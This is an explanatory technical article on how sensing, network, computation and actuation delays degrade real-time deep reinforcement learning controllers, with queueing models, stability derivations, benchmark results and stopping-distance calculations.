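# Timing delays in real-time deep reinforcement learning and their effect on safety

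## What are the delays in a learned control loop, and where do they come from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Engineers use this method to build controllers for walking robots, robot arms, drones and vehicles. These controllers have to work in real time, because the machine keeps moving while its sensors measure, its network computes and its motors respond. These steps usually take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so every action responds to a situation that has already passed. This lag is the control loop's timing delay. A short delay may only make the machine clumsier, but a long or irregular one can make it unsafe by causing it to oscillate, fall or hit something.

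### States, actions and a world that stands still

In the standard description of reinforcement learning, the environment is in some state at each time step, the controller picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a number called the reward measures how good the step was. For a four-legged robot, the state might consist of the joint angles, the joint speeds and the tilt of the body. The action might be a target position for each joint, and the reward might be the forward speed minus a penalty for falling. The policy is the learned function, usually a neural network, that maps the information available to the controller to an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by γ^k for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

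Mathematically, this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward function R and the discount factor γ. The name refers to the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy that receives the current state therefore needs no memory. A delay prevents the policy from acting on the current state, even though the machine's physics stay the same.

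The definition doesn't include the time it takes to choose an action. This omission is harmless in a simulator, where time moves only while the simulation advances. In *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018) broke a typical simulated experiment into six computations that run one after another: computing the control signal, advancing the simulation, reading the sensors, assembling the observation and reward, updating the network, and choosing the next action. On the physical arm they then used, time passed during all six, so even the order of the computations mattered. They advised sending each action before starting to learn from the previous one.

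The standard reinforcement learning setting assumes that the environment can be paused while the agent computes, which *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) calls unrealistic. Researchers have accounted for computing time in different ways. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) gave the policy exactly one time step to compute, during which the environment carries out the previous action. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) let the environment advance at fixed intervals whether or not the agent has finished computing. At each step, the environment applies whatever action has arrived, or a default such as doing nothing if none has. Their agents play Pac-Man and Tetris with a search procedure that finds better moves the longer it runs, so part of the delay is a choice. *Roboclock*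 (November 2026), a benchmark for robot policies, still freezes the physics while the policy computes. It then restores the frozen state and runs the physics forward by the measured computing time under the earlier commands before applying the new ones.

### From the sensor to the motor

*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the round-trip delay into observation delay, inference delay and execution delay. Observation delay runs from the measurement of a state to its arrival at the policy. Inference delay is the time the policy needs to compute an action. Execution delay runs from the choice of an action to its effect on the machine.

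The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) formally defines observation and execution delays. With an observation delay of τₒ steps, the policy receives the old state s(t − τₒ) instead of s(t). With an execution delay of τₐ steps, the next state depends on the old action a(t − τₐ) instead of a(t). When several machines coordinate, such as trucks in a platoon, the survey adds a communication delay, because each machine reacts to old states of its neighbours.

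Lee and colleagues treat observation, inference and execution delay alike because only their sum matters for the decision. That seems right for constant delays. When delays vary, however, the agent can use a timestamp to tell how long an observation took to arrive, but not how long the action it is choosing will take to arrive. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) focuses on this asymmetry.

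In a robot arm's control loop, some of the delay arises before the camera image reaches the computer. The camera collects light and reads out its sensor before it timestamps the image. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026), a study of fast arm control, notes that the true exposure can therefore precede the timestamp. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured these delays by pointing the camera at a screen that displayed the computer's clock. They compared the displayed time with the camera's timestamp and the image's arrival time. The timestamp came 17.7 ms after exposure, and the image reached the computer 32.8 ms after that.

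Filtering can add further delay. Controllers often smooth a noisy signal by averaging the latest samples. If the signal is changing steadily, the average equals its value at the middle of the window, so averaging five samples taken 10 ms apart gives a value that is 20 ms old.

The image then goes through preprocessing and perhaps a network transfer, and waits in a queue until the policy can start on it. Wu and colleagues ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a large network that turns images and a verbal instruction into robot movements). It took 61.6 ms on average. The arm needed another 15.3 ms to follow the command after it was sent. These four figures add up to about 127 ms from light to motion, excluding preprocessing, transfers and queues. The same team then cut the computing time by 64%, to 22.0 ms. This reduces the total by only 31%, to 88 ms, because the camera and the motors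 are as slow as before.

Part of the delay comes from the motor. According to *Realtime-VLA V2*, many lightweight arms use a simple position controller that pushes the joint in proportion to its distance from the target. During steady motion, the joint trails the command by a constant time, which is longer when the controller's gain is lower. When the motion starts or stops, the error decays exponentially. The joint therefore begins to respond early but arrives late, so a single number for "execution delay" is an approximation.

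*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) reports the time taken by every stage of the loop on a miniature car. The car's camera sends images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, where a small network computes steering and speed. The command returns over Wi-Fi to a controller chip on the car. The network is trained by imitation learning, in which it copies recorded human driving, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning would use the same loop. The table covers 528 frames, and the 95th percentile is the time that 95% of frames do not exceed.

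| Stage | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | Maximum (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to computer | 27.4 | 30.6 | 44.1 |
| Image decoding | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Wait before the network starts | 13.0 | 26.3 | 74.8 |
| Network computation | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Command from computer to car | 3.4 | 65.6 | 234.6 |
| Controller chip to motor signal | 7.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| Whole path | 59.5 | 118.7 | 308.1 |

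The other rows do not add up to the last one because each row is a median, and medians generally can't be added to get the median of the total. Computation accounts for 4% of the delay on the typical path. The wait before computation lasts five times as long, which Couto and colleagues attribute to scheduling slack. The return link adds little delay at the median but is the largest source of delay in the worst cases.

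Published delay totals are not directly comparable because they cover different parts of the control loop. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 30 ms from sensor to computer, 5 ms of processing and 5 ms of inference for an arm-control policy trained with reinforcement learning. It calls the 40 ms total end-to-end, although this excludes the arm's response. In *PhyAI*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure from sensor exposure until the low-level controller accepts the command. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a platform on which a robot plays video games by watching a screen and moving a real joystick. The reported delay of about 165 ms includes drawing the picture on the screen and moving the joystick, but excludes the neural network's computation.

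### What makes a stage slower

Congestion lengthens transmission because packets that reach a busy link wait behind those already there. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) found in *Offload or Overload* that mobile robots can saturate a network by continuously streaming camera images to a remote computer. Compressing the images reduces the load on the link but could lower accuracy in manipulation and mapping by nearly 20%. An attacker can also cause congestion.

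Retransmission is a separate cause of delay. Under TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, the sender repeats a lost packet, and the receiver holds back everything that came after it until the repeat arrives. This suits file transfers, which must be complete, but for a controller the newest image is usually more useful than a complete set. Couto and colleagues therefore sent their images by UDP, a simpler protocol without repeats, so a late frame is lost and leaves a gap in the data but doesn't hold up the frames after it.

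Requests can also queue at the processor. Pohland and colleagues found that inference times rose when several robots shared the same hardware. Part of the reason is batching, in which a graphics processor handles many requests together. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured a data-centre processor taking about 320 ms to handle 32 simultaneous requests to π0.5. That is an efficient 100 requests per second, but each of the 32 robots would wait the full 320 ms for its answer. Some models are slow even with the hardware to themselves. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which predicts future video along with the robot's actions, took 1.18 s on eight processors even after the team had halved its time.

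Heat can add delay after a computer has been running for a while, because a chip lowers its clock speed as it approaches its temperature limit (throttling). In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran a language model continuously on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer common in robots, in a chamber at 48 °C. After 22 minutes the chip reached 98.6 °C and began to slow down in stages. From the 45th minute on, the model took 2.43 times as long as before to produce its first output, and full speed returned only after a restart. The time for each further word rose by only 11%, so the slowdown depends on the kind of computation, and a control policy might slow down more or less than a language model.

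In the same experiments, heat also spread from the graphics processor to the main processor, which warmed by 0.86 degrees for each degree the graphics processor warmed. According to the survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a busy graphics processor in a robot can cause the main processor to throttle, which slows services unrelated to the model, and a five-minute latency test will miss these effects.

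### Inputs of different ages

Most robots have several inputs, each with its own delay. On the arm that Wu and colleagues measured, an image was about 50 ms old on arrival and a reading of the joint angles 26 ms old. A policy that combined the two as they arrived would pair the arm's position with a view of the scene from about 24 ms earlier. The mismatch can be far larger. *FELT* (2026), a study of touch and vision in manipulation, had to shift its camera timestamps by 315 ms, its touch-sensor timestamps by 20 ms and its joint timestamps by 1 ms.

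When sensors sample at different rates, the ages of their readings vary even if every delay is constant. A camera that delivers 30 images per second leaves the policy with the same image for 33 ms, and the image gets older during that time. A touch sensor that reports 100 times per second adds at most 10 ms to the age caused by its transmission delay.

Correcting for a measurement's age requires knowing when it was taken, but each sensor keeps time with its own oscillator, and no two oscillators run at quite the same speed. According to *CooperScene* (2026), a driving dataset, having the central computer timestamp each measurement on arrival is inaccurate because the timestamp then includes varying network and operating system delays. *CATS-V2V* (2025), another driving dataset, reports that earlier collections typically contain clock offsets above 20 ms. At a relative speed of 72 km/h, a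 20 ms offset shifts an object's apparent position by 40 cm.

Good synchronisation is not expensive. In *Simultaneous Triggering and Synchronization of Sensors and Onboard Computers*, Nissov, Khedekar and Alexis (2025) used off-the-shelf parts to trigger the sensors from a microcontroller and keep the robot's main computer synchronised with it to within a few millionths of a second. They criticise earlier designs that synchronised the sensors with one another but left the main computer on its own clock. A separate clock is adequate for recording data, but it complicates control because the computer has no way to determine how old its inputs are. Even a perfect common clock has limits. *Tacinf* (2026), which describes a system for recording touch data, points out that shared time makes timestamps comparable but does not make the measurements simultaneous.

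Many policies receive the last few observations as a sequence without timestamps, which assumes that consecutive observations are a fixed time apart. *Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks objects from a conveyor belt. If an object has moved 2 cm between two images, it is travelling at 1 m/s if the images are 20 ms apart and at 0.1 m/s if they are 200 ms apart. In the paper's simulation, a policy trained by imitation without timestamps succeeded in 73.1% of attempts under the timing it was trained on, but in only 15.6% when sensor rates and delays varied moderately. A policy that received the time of each observation and of each planned action fell from 82.0% to 77.6%. The timestamps account for only part of that advantage, because this policy was also trained on varied timing. Training the policy without timestamps on varied timing raised its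 average success rate over all disturbed conditions from 6.3% to 26.9%.

Measurements can also get lost or arrive out of order. After a packet is lost, the policy has only the previous measurement, which gets one step older with every step. When delays are random, a newer state can arrive before an older one, or two can arrive together. Lee and colleagues use states strictly in the order they were created, so a state that arrives early has to wait for its predecessor. Couto and colleagues set their recording to ten frames per second but got between 7.5 and 7.9, with single gaps of up to 1.04 s. Lost packets explain little of this, since the loss on the same radio was about 1%. The computer dropped most of the missing frames when it selected which ones to process.

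### From milliseconds to control steps

The theory of reinforcement learning counts time in steps, so a delay in milliseconds needs converting. A control step is the fixed interval at which the machine applies an action. Suppose it is 20 ms, and that a robot needs 33 ms to capture and read out an image, 25 ms to transmit it, 40 ms to compute an action and 12 ms to carry the action out. The round-trip delay is

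33 + 25 + 40 + 12 = 110 ms, and 110 / 20 = 5.5, which rounds up to 6 steps.

The delay is rounded up because an action that is ready between two steps waits for the next step. Wikman and colleagues define their delay as the rounded-up sum of the times for observing, computing and applying, and *Roboclock* also rounds computing time up to the next control step. During those six steps, the machine carries out actions that the policy chose earlier. The latest observation does not yet show the effects of these in-flight actions.

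The order matters when adding the delays and rounding to whole steps. Rounding each stage separately, instead of rounding the sum, gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 steps. That would be correct for a machine on which every stage waits for the same tick, but real machines often fall between these two cases. On the miniature car, the policy runs 10 times per second, the computer repeats its latest command 50 times per second, and the motor loop runs 100 times per second, so a measurement can wait for a tick more than once.

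A delay counted in steps is hard to interpret unless the step length is also given. The same 110 ms delay takes up 11 steps of 10 ms or 3 steps of 50 ms. The count can also change if the delay varies from step to step, a variation engineers call jitter. In the example, the delay ends 10 ms before the end of the sixth step. If it ranged evenly from 100 to 130 ms, two thirds of the actions would take 6 steps and a third would take 7. A control step for which no new action arrives in time is called a deadline miss, and the machine must then use a fallback, such as repeating the last action.

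### Why the mean misleads

Designing for the average delay fails, and the simplest model in queueing theory, the M/M/1 queue, shows why. Packets arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate λ. A single server, here a network link, handles them in order of arrival at an average rate μ, and the handling times follow an exponential distribution. (Each M stands for "memoryless", the 1 for the single server.) If λ is smaller than μ, the queue settles into a steady state, in which the probability of finding n packets in the system is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, with ρ = λ/μ.

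The distribution of the delay follows in a few lines. A packet that finds n others ahead of it leaves after n + 1 completions, the last of which is its own. By the formula for n, each completion is the packet's own with probability 1 − ρ, independently of the ones before. Completions occur at rate μ, so the packet's departure occurs at rate μ(1 − ρ) = μ − λ. Its time T in the system is therefore exponential as well:

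P(T > t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t), with mean 1/(μ − λ).

If a link can handle 100 packets per second and receives 80, handling one packet takes 10 ms on average, but the mean time in the system is 1/20 s, or 50 ms, most of it spent waiting. The 99.9th percentile, which one packet in a thousand exceeds, is ln(1000)/20 s, about 345 ms. At 80 packets per second, such a packet arrives every 12.5 s on average. A designer who allowed three 20 ms control steps because the mean was 50 ms would cover only 70% of the packets.

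If traffic grows to 95 packets per second, the mean delay rises to 200 ms and the 99.9th percentile to about 1.4 s. Every delay is four times as long, although traffic has grown by less than a fifth. A robot that passed its tests on a quiet network can therefore face these delays on a busy one, even if no component is faulty.

The model also has no maximum delay. Wikman and colleagues used an M/M/1 queue as one of their test cases, with 0.33 arrivals and 0.75 completions per control step, and took 16 steps as a cautious worst case. By the formula above, about one packet in 830 is delayed by more than 16 steps.

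The queueing model underestimates the longest delays relative to the median, at least for the miniature car. On the car's command link, the 95th percentile was 19 times the median, compared with 4.3 times in an exponential distribution. The model might have been expected to err in the other direction, because a control loop sends its packets at regular intervals, which causes less queueing than the random arrivals the model assumes. That assumption better suits a link that many senders share.

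### Good and bad periods

The queue model doesn't represent a link that usually works well but sometimes works badly for a while because of interference, an overloaded computer or many other users. The Gilbert-Elliott model, developed in the early 1960s to describe transmission errors that come in bursts, can represent such a link. The link is in either a good or a bad state, each with its own distribution of delays, and at each step it switches state with a small fixed probability.

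In one version used in Wikman and colleagues' experiments, the good state turns bad with probability 1/125 per step and the bad state turns good with probability 1/20, so good periods last 125 steps on average and bad periods last 20. The delay is 1 step, or occasionally 2, in a good period and 22 to 24 steps in a bad one. The link spends about 14% of its time in the bad state. The mean delay is 4.1 steps, although the actual delay is never between 3 and 21 steps.

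How delays cluster matters as much as how long they are. If each packet independently had a 14% chance of being late, a policy would seldom go long without fresh information. In the Gilbert-Elliott model, however, when one packet falls in a bad period, the next has a 95% chance of doing so too. A controller that can tolerate two or three late packets in a row may fail if twenty in a row are late.

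Real networks behave in a similar way. Mahmood and colleagues had already recorded packets that a robot arm sent every 8 ms. The packets arrived between 7.8 and 8.6 ms apart over a cable, and between 0.2 and 127 ms apart over Wi-Fi. The very short gaps are a sign of jams, in which packets pile up behind a late one and then arrive almost together.

Wikman and colleagues made longer recordings on two Wi-Fi networks at their university, one in a library during the busy lunch hours and one in an office after work. A laptop sent a 12,000-byte packet every 8 ms, roughly the amount of data that their control method exchanges. A server on a wired connection returned each packet immediately, and the laptop recorded the round-trip time, rounded up to a multiple of 8 ms. Each recording contains 100,000 packets and lasts a little over 13 minutes.

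| Round-trip delay, in steps of 8 ms | Library | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.83 | 1.16 |
| 99th percentile | 16 | 5 |
| Maximum | 49 | 49 |

The two networks have the same median delay but different means. A designer who rounded the library's mean up to 3 steps would still greatly underestimate the longest delays, since one packet in a hundred is delayed by more than 16 steps and the maximum is about 390 ms. The delays are also correlated in time. They alternate between calm stretches and bursts, a pattern Wikman and colleagues compare to a Gilbert-Elliott model with a more complicated bad state. Some of the bunching probably comes from their use of TCP, in which one lost packet holds up those behind it. With UDP, the same losses would have appeared as gaps.

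The recordings measure only network delay. The server replied without computing anything, and no camera or motor was involved, so a robot on the library's Wi-Fi would have the delays of its other stages on top of every figure in the table. The 13 minutes of recording on each network also do not establish the largest possible delay. Even in the quiet office, where 99% of packets returned within 5 steps, one packet took 49 steps.

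## Why does a delay degrade a policy trained without it?

A policy trained without delay learns to respond to the present state. On a real machine, its commands respond to a stale measurement, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. Its corrections therefore arrive late, which can make the machine overshoot and oscillate. The measurement also leaves out what has happened since it was taken, so the same observation can require different actions at different times.

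### Corrections that arrive late

Let x be a quantity that should be zero, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. A simple controller pushes x back at a rate proportional to its size, with a strength k called the gain. Without delay, x shrinks smoothly and never crosses zero. With a total delay of T, the controller responds to an old value:

x′(t) = −k · x(t − T).

Suppose k is 10 per second, T is 100 ms, and x has been 1 for some time when the controller starts. For the first 100 ms the controller receives only the old value of 1, so x falls steadily to 0. The controller should now stop pushing, but for the next 100 ms it receives the positive values from the descent and pushes x to −0.5. It then corrects in the other direction, again for too long. Each swing is about half the size of the previous one, so x eventually settles. With a delay of 200 ms, the first swing reaches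 −1.5 and later swings keep growing.

To find where the behaviour changes, try a solution of the form x = e^(st). Substituting it gives s = −k·e^(−sT), or, with z = sT,

z·e^z = −kT.

For real z, the left side has a minimum of −1/e, at z = −1. A real solution, meaning a decay without oscillation, therefore exists only if kT is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Above that value, every solution for s is complex and x crosses zero repeatedly. With k at 10 per second, overshoot begins at a delay of about 37 ms.

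The swings still die out as long as every s has a negative real part. At the edge of stability, s is purely imaginary, s = iω, and the equation splits into cos(ωT) = 0 and ω = k·sin(ωT). The smallest solution is ωT = π/2 with ω = k, so instability begins at kT = π/2, a delay of 157 ms in the example. One full swing then takes four times the delay, so each correction comes a quarter of a swing late and the controller pushes hardest just as x passes through zero.

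Both thresholds depend only on the product kT, so a controller with a lower gain tolerates a longer delay. In the undelayed equation, a higher gain only makes x return to zero faster. Training without delay therefore favours the strong reactions that a delay turns into oscillation, unless the reward penalises effort or jerky motion.

A balancing machine has less freedom to lower its gain, because it falls if the controller is too weak. Suppose that x grows at rate a when left alone:

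x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T).

The gain k must exceed a to stop the growth. Setting s = iω again gives an upper limit of k = a/cos θ, where θ = ωT solves tan θ = θ/(aT). Between 0 and π/2, tan θ is larger than θ, so a solution exists only if aT is below 1. As aT approaches 1, θ shrinks to 0 and the upper limit falls to a, which is also the lower limit. Once aT reaches 1, no gain stabilises the system. For a = 5 per second, any gain above 5 works without delay. The gain must lie between 5 and 12.7 at 100 ms, and between 5 and 5.8 at 180 ms. At 200 ms, no gain works.

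This limit applies to proportional feedback, which uses only the latest measurement. A controller that also uses its own recent commands can exceed it. Even then, a disturbance grows by a factor of e^(aT), or 2.7 at aT = 1, before the controller can respond.

Learned policies for balancing tasks are sensitive to delay too. In CartPole, a standard test in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, a 100 ms delay can halve the survival time, according to *CALF* (2026), a framework for training policies that act over a network. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with many methods, froze them and then disturbed the simulation. Even with the most robust methods, latency cut a simulated hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late action while balancing leads to a fall, not just slower movement. Among the methods that learn by interacting with the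 simulator, the one that performed best under delayed execution varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training. That training contained no delay, so some tolerance for delay can come from a general tolerance for error.

### One observation, opposite actions

A simple example shows what an old measurement leaves out. A cart moves along a line by +1 (right) or −1 (left) at every step, with a cliff at position 5. The reward at each step is the cart's position, so rewards are higher near the edge, but going over ends the run. Without delay, the best policy is to move right at position 3 or below and left at position 4. The cart then alternates between 3 and 4 and averages a reward of 3.5 per step.

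With a delay of one step, suppose the policy receives position 3. If the in-flight action was +1, the cart is already at 4 and should move left, because another move to the right would take it over the cliff. If the in-flight action was −1, the cart is at 2 and should move right. The same observation therefore requires opposite actions, depending on the action in flight.

The policy trained without delay always moves right when it observes position 3. Starting from position 2, it drives the cart to 3, then to 4, and then over the cliff while the latest observation is still 3. A more cautious policy that turns back at 3 avoids the fall, but the cart then swings between 1 and 4 and earns only 2.5 per step. A policy that receives the in-flight action along with the observation can add the two to get the true position and earn 3.5 per step again.

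The observation no longer has the Markov property. Whatever the policy chooses on receiving 3, the next observation will be 4 or 2, depending on an action it chose earlier. The usual justification for a policy without memory therefore no longer holds. Alves Neto classifies delay as a form of partial observability, in which the policy must infer the state from incomplete information. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, describe the loss of the Markov property on the Mini Pupper 2, a cheap four-legged robot with a measured delay of more than 50 ms. Giving the policy the augmented state, which consists of the last observed state and the in-flight actions, restores the property.

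Missing information about in-flight actions, which have been chosen but not yet carried out, can account for most of the lost performance. *RAPAC-DP* (2026) compares two versions of a robot policy on 12 environments from Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks. With a delay of four steps, the version that ignored in-flight actions kept 21.2% of its undelayed performance, while the version that took them into account kept 81.4%.

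### Credit for the wrong action

Training on the delayed machine itself may not solve the problem, because the delay also disrupts learning. Many algorithms learn from records that contain an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. They assume that the recorded action produced the reward and the next observation, but with a delay, an earlier action produced them.

Suppose the cart's commands take effect one step late. The policy sends "right" and then "left", but the cart is at 4 when "right" takes effect, so it goes over the cliff. The record for that step pairs the fall with "left", the command that would have saved the cart. Because the return includes later rewards, the fall also lowers the return for "right". But the same observation and action lead to a fall in some runs and not in others, so the learned value is an average over situations that call for opposite actions.

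For example, in a student project, *Testing Real-Time Reinforcement Learning in Duckiematrix*, Gagné-Labelle, Sasseville and Bosteels (2025) trained a simulated car to follow a lane under fixed delays. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave one version of the policy its previous action as an extra input. At a delay of 0.1 s, the version without this input failed, with an average reward of −2.0, while the version with it reached 12.2. At 0.5 s, the rewards were 19.1 without the input and 27.8 with it. Both versions failed at 1.0 s.

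These results do not establish the apparent threshold between 0.5 and 1.0 s. The students attribute the failure at 1.0 s to too little training (200 episodes) and exclude it from their comparisons. They also cannot explain why both versions scored higher at 0.5 s than at any shorter delay. Duckietown's *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning in Duckiematrix*, a short summary of the project, lists the failures at 1.0 s without the caveat about training.

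### Loss that even the best policy cannot avoid

The loss from a delay has two parts. The unavoidable part is the difference in performance between the best possible policy without the delay and the best possible policy with it. A better policy or better training could avoid the rest, at least in principle.

If the world is deterministic and the policy has the in-flight actions, as in the cart example, the delay causes no unavoidable loss. Wikman and colleagues explain that, with a perfect model, the policy can compute exactly which state its action will meet and plan as if there were no delay.

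Randomness changes this, as their coin example shows. A fair coin is tossed at every step, and the policy earns 1 for naming the face that is showing. The policy is always right without delay, but with a delay of one step it has to name the result of a toss it has not seen. No policy, however long it is trained, can then be right more than half the time, so the best achievable value falls by half.

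A milder version of the same loss occurs if the cart's wheels sometimes slip. Suppose one move in ten leaves the cart where it was. After an observation of 3 and an in-flight move to the right, the cart is at 4 with probability 0.9 and still at 3 with probability 0.1. If a fall is penalized heavily enough, the best policy moves left whether the cart is at 4 or 3, even though it could safely move right from 3.

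*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* relates the unavoidable loss to the number of steps that pass during inference and the predictability of the environment. It measures predictability by the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. If the most likely next state has probability 0.99 at every step, a forecast of the most likely path over six steps is correct 94% of the time. At 0.9 per step, this falls to 53%.

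A related result covers robot policies that choose action chunks, or sequences of future actions. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) defines ω as the amount an ideal policy loses by choosing its next chunk d steps early. Under certain conditions on the environment, a standard learning method ends up at most ω/(1 − γ^(k − d)) below the best undelayed policy, where k is the chunk length and γ the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, chunks of 10 actions and a delay of 4 steps, the bound is about 17 times ω. The bound is small when choosing early makes almost no difference, but a modest loss at each decision can add up.

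In practice, policies lose performance even where in theory they need not. Wikman and colleagues trained a new policy for each of several constant delays in two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. They used BPQL, a training algorithm designed for delays, which had access to the in-flight actions. They also added random noise to the actions, with a standard deviation given as a percentage of each action's range. The table shows some of the average returns.

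| Delay (steps) | HalfCheetah, no noise | HalfCheetah, 20% noise | Humanoid, no noise | Humanoid, 2.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,159 | 4,929 | 5,266 | 5,292 |
| 9 | 5,778 | 2,903 | 5,483 | 5,385 |
| 15 | 5,862 | 1,907 | 5,384 | 5,457 |
| 18 | 5,730 | 2,042 | 5,207 | 1,692 |
| 24 | 3,903 | 1,301 | 3,639 | 740 |

Without noise both tasks are deterministic, so the drop in HalfCheetah's return from 8,159 to 5,730 is avoidable in theory, because the algorithm had all the information it needed but did not find the best policy. With 20% noise, the return falls by 59% over the same range of delays, compared with 30% without noise. Some of the extra loss is probably unavoidable, but noise also makes learning harder, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. In Humanoid, 2.5% noise makes no visible difference at delays of up to 15 steps, but at 18 steps the return is less than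 a third of the noise-free value. The exact delay at which this drop occurs is uncertain because each figure appears to come from a single trained policy.

Results for different algorithms on the same task also show that much of the loss is avoidable. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) reports scores on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is SAC without delay. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, SAC with the augmented state scored 0.61 at a delay of 8 steps, 0.11 at 32 steps and 0.04 at 128 steps. BPQL scored 0.89 at 32 steps with the same information, so most of SAC's loss at that delay came from the difficulty of learning. The loss also depends on the task. On Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target and cannot fall over, SAC still scored 0.89 at 32 steps.

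*At Human Speed* (2018), an early study, reports the same pattern in agents trained on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 ms. Longer delays clearly lowered scores in every game except Ms. Pac-Man, where results were mixed, even though the agents received the full queue of pending actions.

### Lengthening the delay for a fixed policy

To measure how a delay affects a policy trained without it, researchers keep the network fixed and lengthen the delay. Retraining the policy at each delay would instead measure what it can still learn.

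In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, Weng and Yun (2026) tested several versions of a camera-based driving network in the simulator CARLA, with 12 runs per version at each delay. Every version completed at least 11 runs at delays up to 100 ms. Completion began to drop significantly at 150 ms, and at 200 ms no version completed more than one run. With only 12 runs, the completion rates are rough, but the drop is too large to be chance.

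Another driving system degraded more gradually in the same simulator. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a large generative driving model in 660 runs per delay. Its driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, fell from 80 without added delay to 76 at 100 ms, 50 at 500 ms and 11 at 1,000 ms. Successful runs fell from 372 to 344, 110 and 6 at the same delays. Together, the two studies show that driving has no single critical delay, even within one simulator. They do not show which design tolerates delay better, because they used different networks, routes and scores.

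In both experiments, longer delays meant less frequent decisions as well as older information, so some of the degradation may come from deciding less often. Wang and colleagues let the model make its next decision only after the previous command had taken effect, so at a delay of 1,000 ms it decided once per second. Weng and Yun lengthened the control period along with the delay for delays of 100 ms or more.

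*Homeward* (2026) separates the effect of waiting from the effect of acting on old observations, using robot arms in simulation. Its method restores the camera view that a robot policy had during training, which takes extra computing time. In one test, the robot held still for 0.25 s after each observation before carrying out the planned actions, and its success rate changed by −3.7 to +1.2 percentage points. In another test, the robot kept moving and acted on observations that were 0.25 s old, and success fell by 38 to 70 points. The same policies without the restoration method lost 15 to 48 points. The old observations caused the drop, because a plan made for a position the robot has already left repeats movements it has already made. Waiting worked because an arm can safely hold its pose, unlike a running robot or a car in traffic.

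An added delay of 55 ms can be enough to degrade a policy on a real robot arm. The policy in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* was trained without varied latency and still moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 ms. When the researchers raised the inference time from 5 to 60 ms, bringing the total delay to about 95 ms, the arm became jittery and its performance dropped substantially.

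A much longer delay can do little harm if little changes while it lasts. Couto and colleagues tested their miniature car's driving network in a simulation of the car and its track, adding sensing delays of up to 300 ms. The network's accuracy declined gradually, but the car never left the route. They point out that the result holds only for the speed they tested, 0.15 m/s, at which the car travels less than 5 cm in 300 ms.

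## How does latency use up a safety margin?

A full-size car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 6 m during the 300 ms delay that did the miniature car no harm. A moving machine needs free space to stop, and it uses some of that space before it begins to respond. The space left over is its safety margin, so a longer delay shrinks the margin even if the policy then chooses the right action.

### Stopping distance

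Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when an obstacle appears ahead. During the delay T the car keeps its speed and covers vT. It then brakes at a constant rate a. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers another v²/(2a). The total is

d = vT + v²/(2a).

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² takes 33.3 m to stop, and each 100 ms of delay adds 2 m. This braking rate is realistic. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a maximum braking rate of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.75 s, both from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems.

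Often the free distance is fixed, for example by a bend or by the range of the sensors, and the car has to adapt its speed. Solving the equation for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²T² + 2ad) − aT.

The table applies both formulas with a = 6 m/s². The last column is for a car that has 40 m of clear road and drives at 21.3 m/s, the highest safe speed for a delay of 100 ms, but turns out to have a longer delay.

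| Actual delay (ms) | Stopping distance from 20 m/s (m) | Highest safe speed with 40 m clear (m/s) | Impact speed if the car planned for 100 ms (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.3 | 21.3 | 0 |
| 300 | 39.3 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 43.3 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| 750 | 48.3 | 17.9 | 12.9 |

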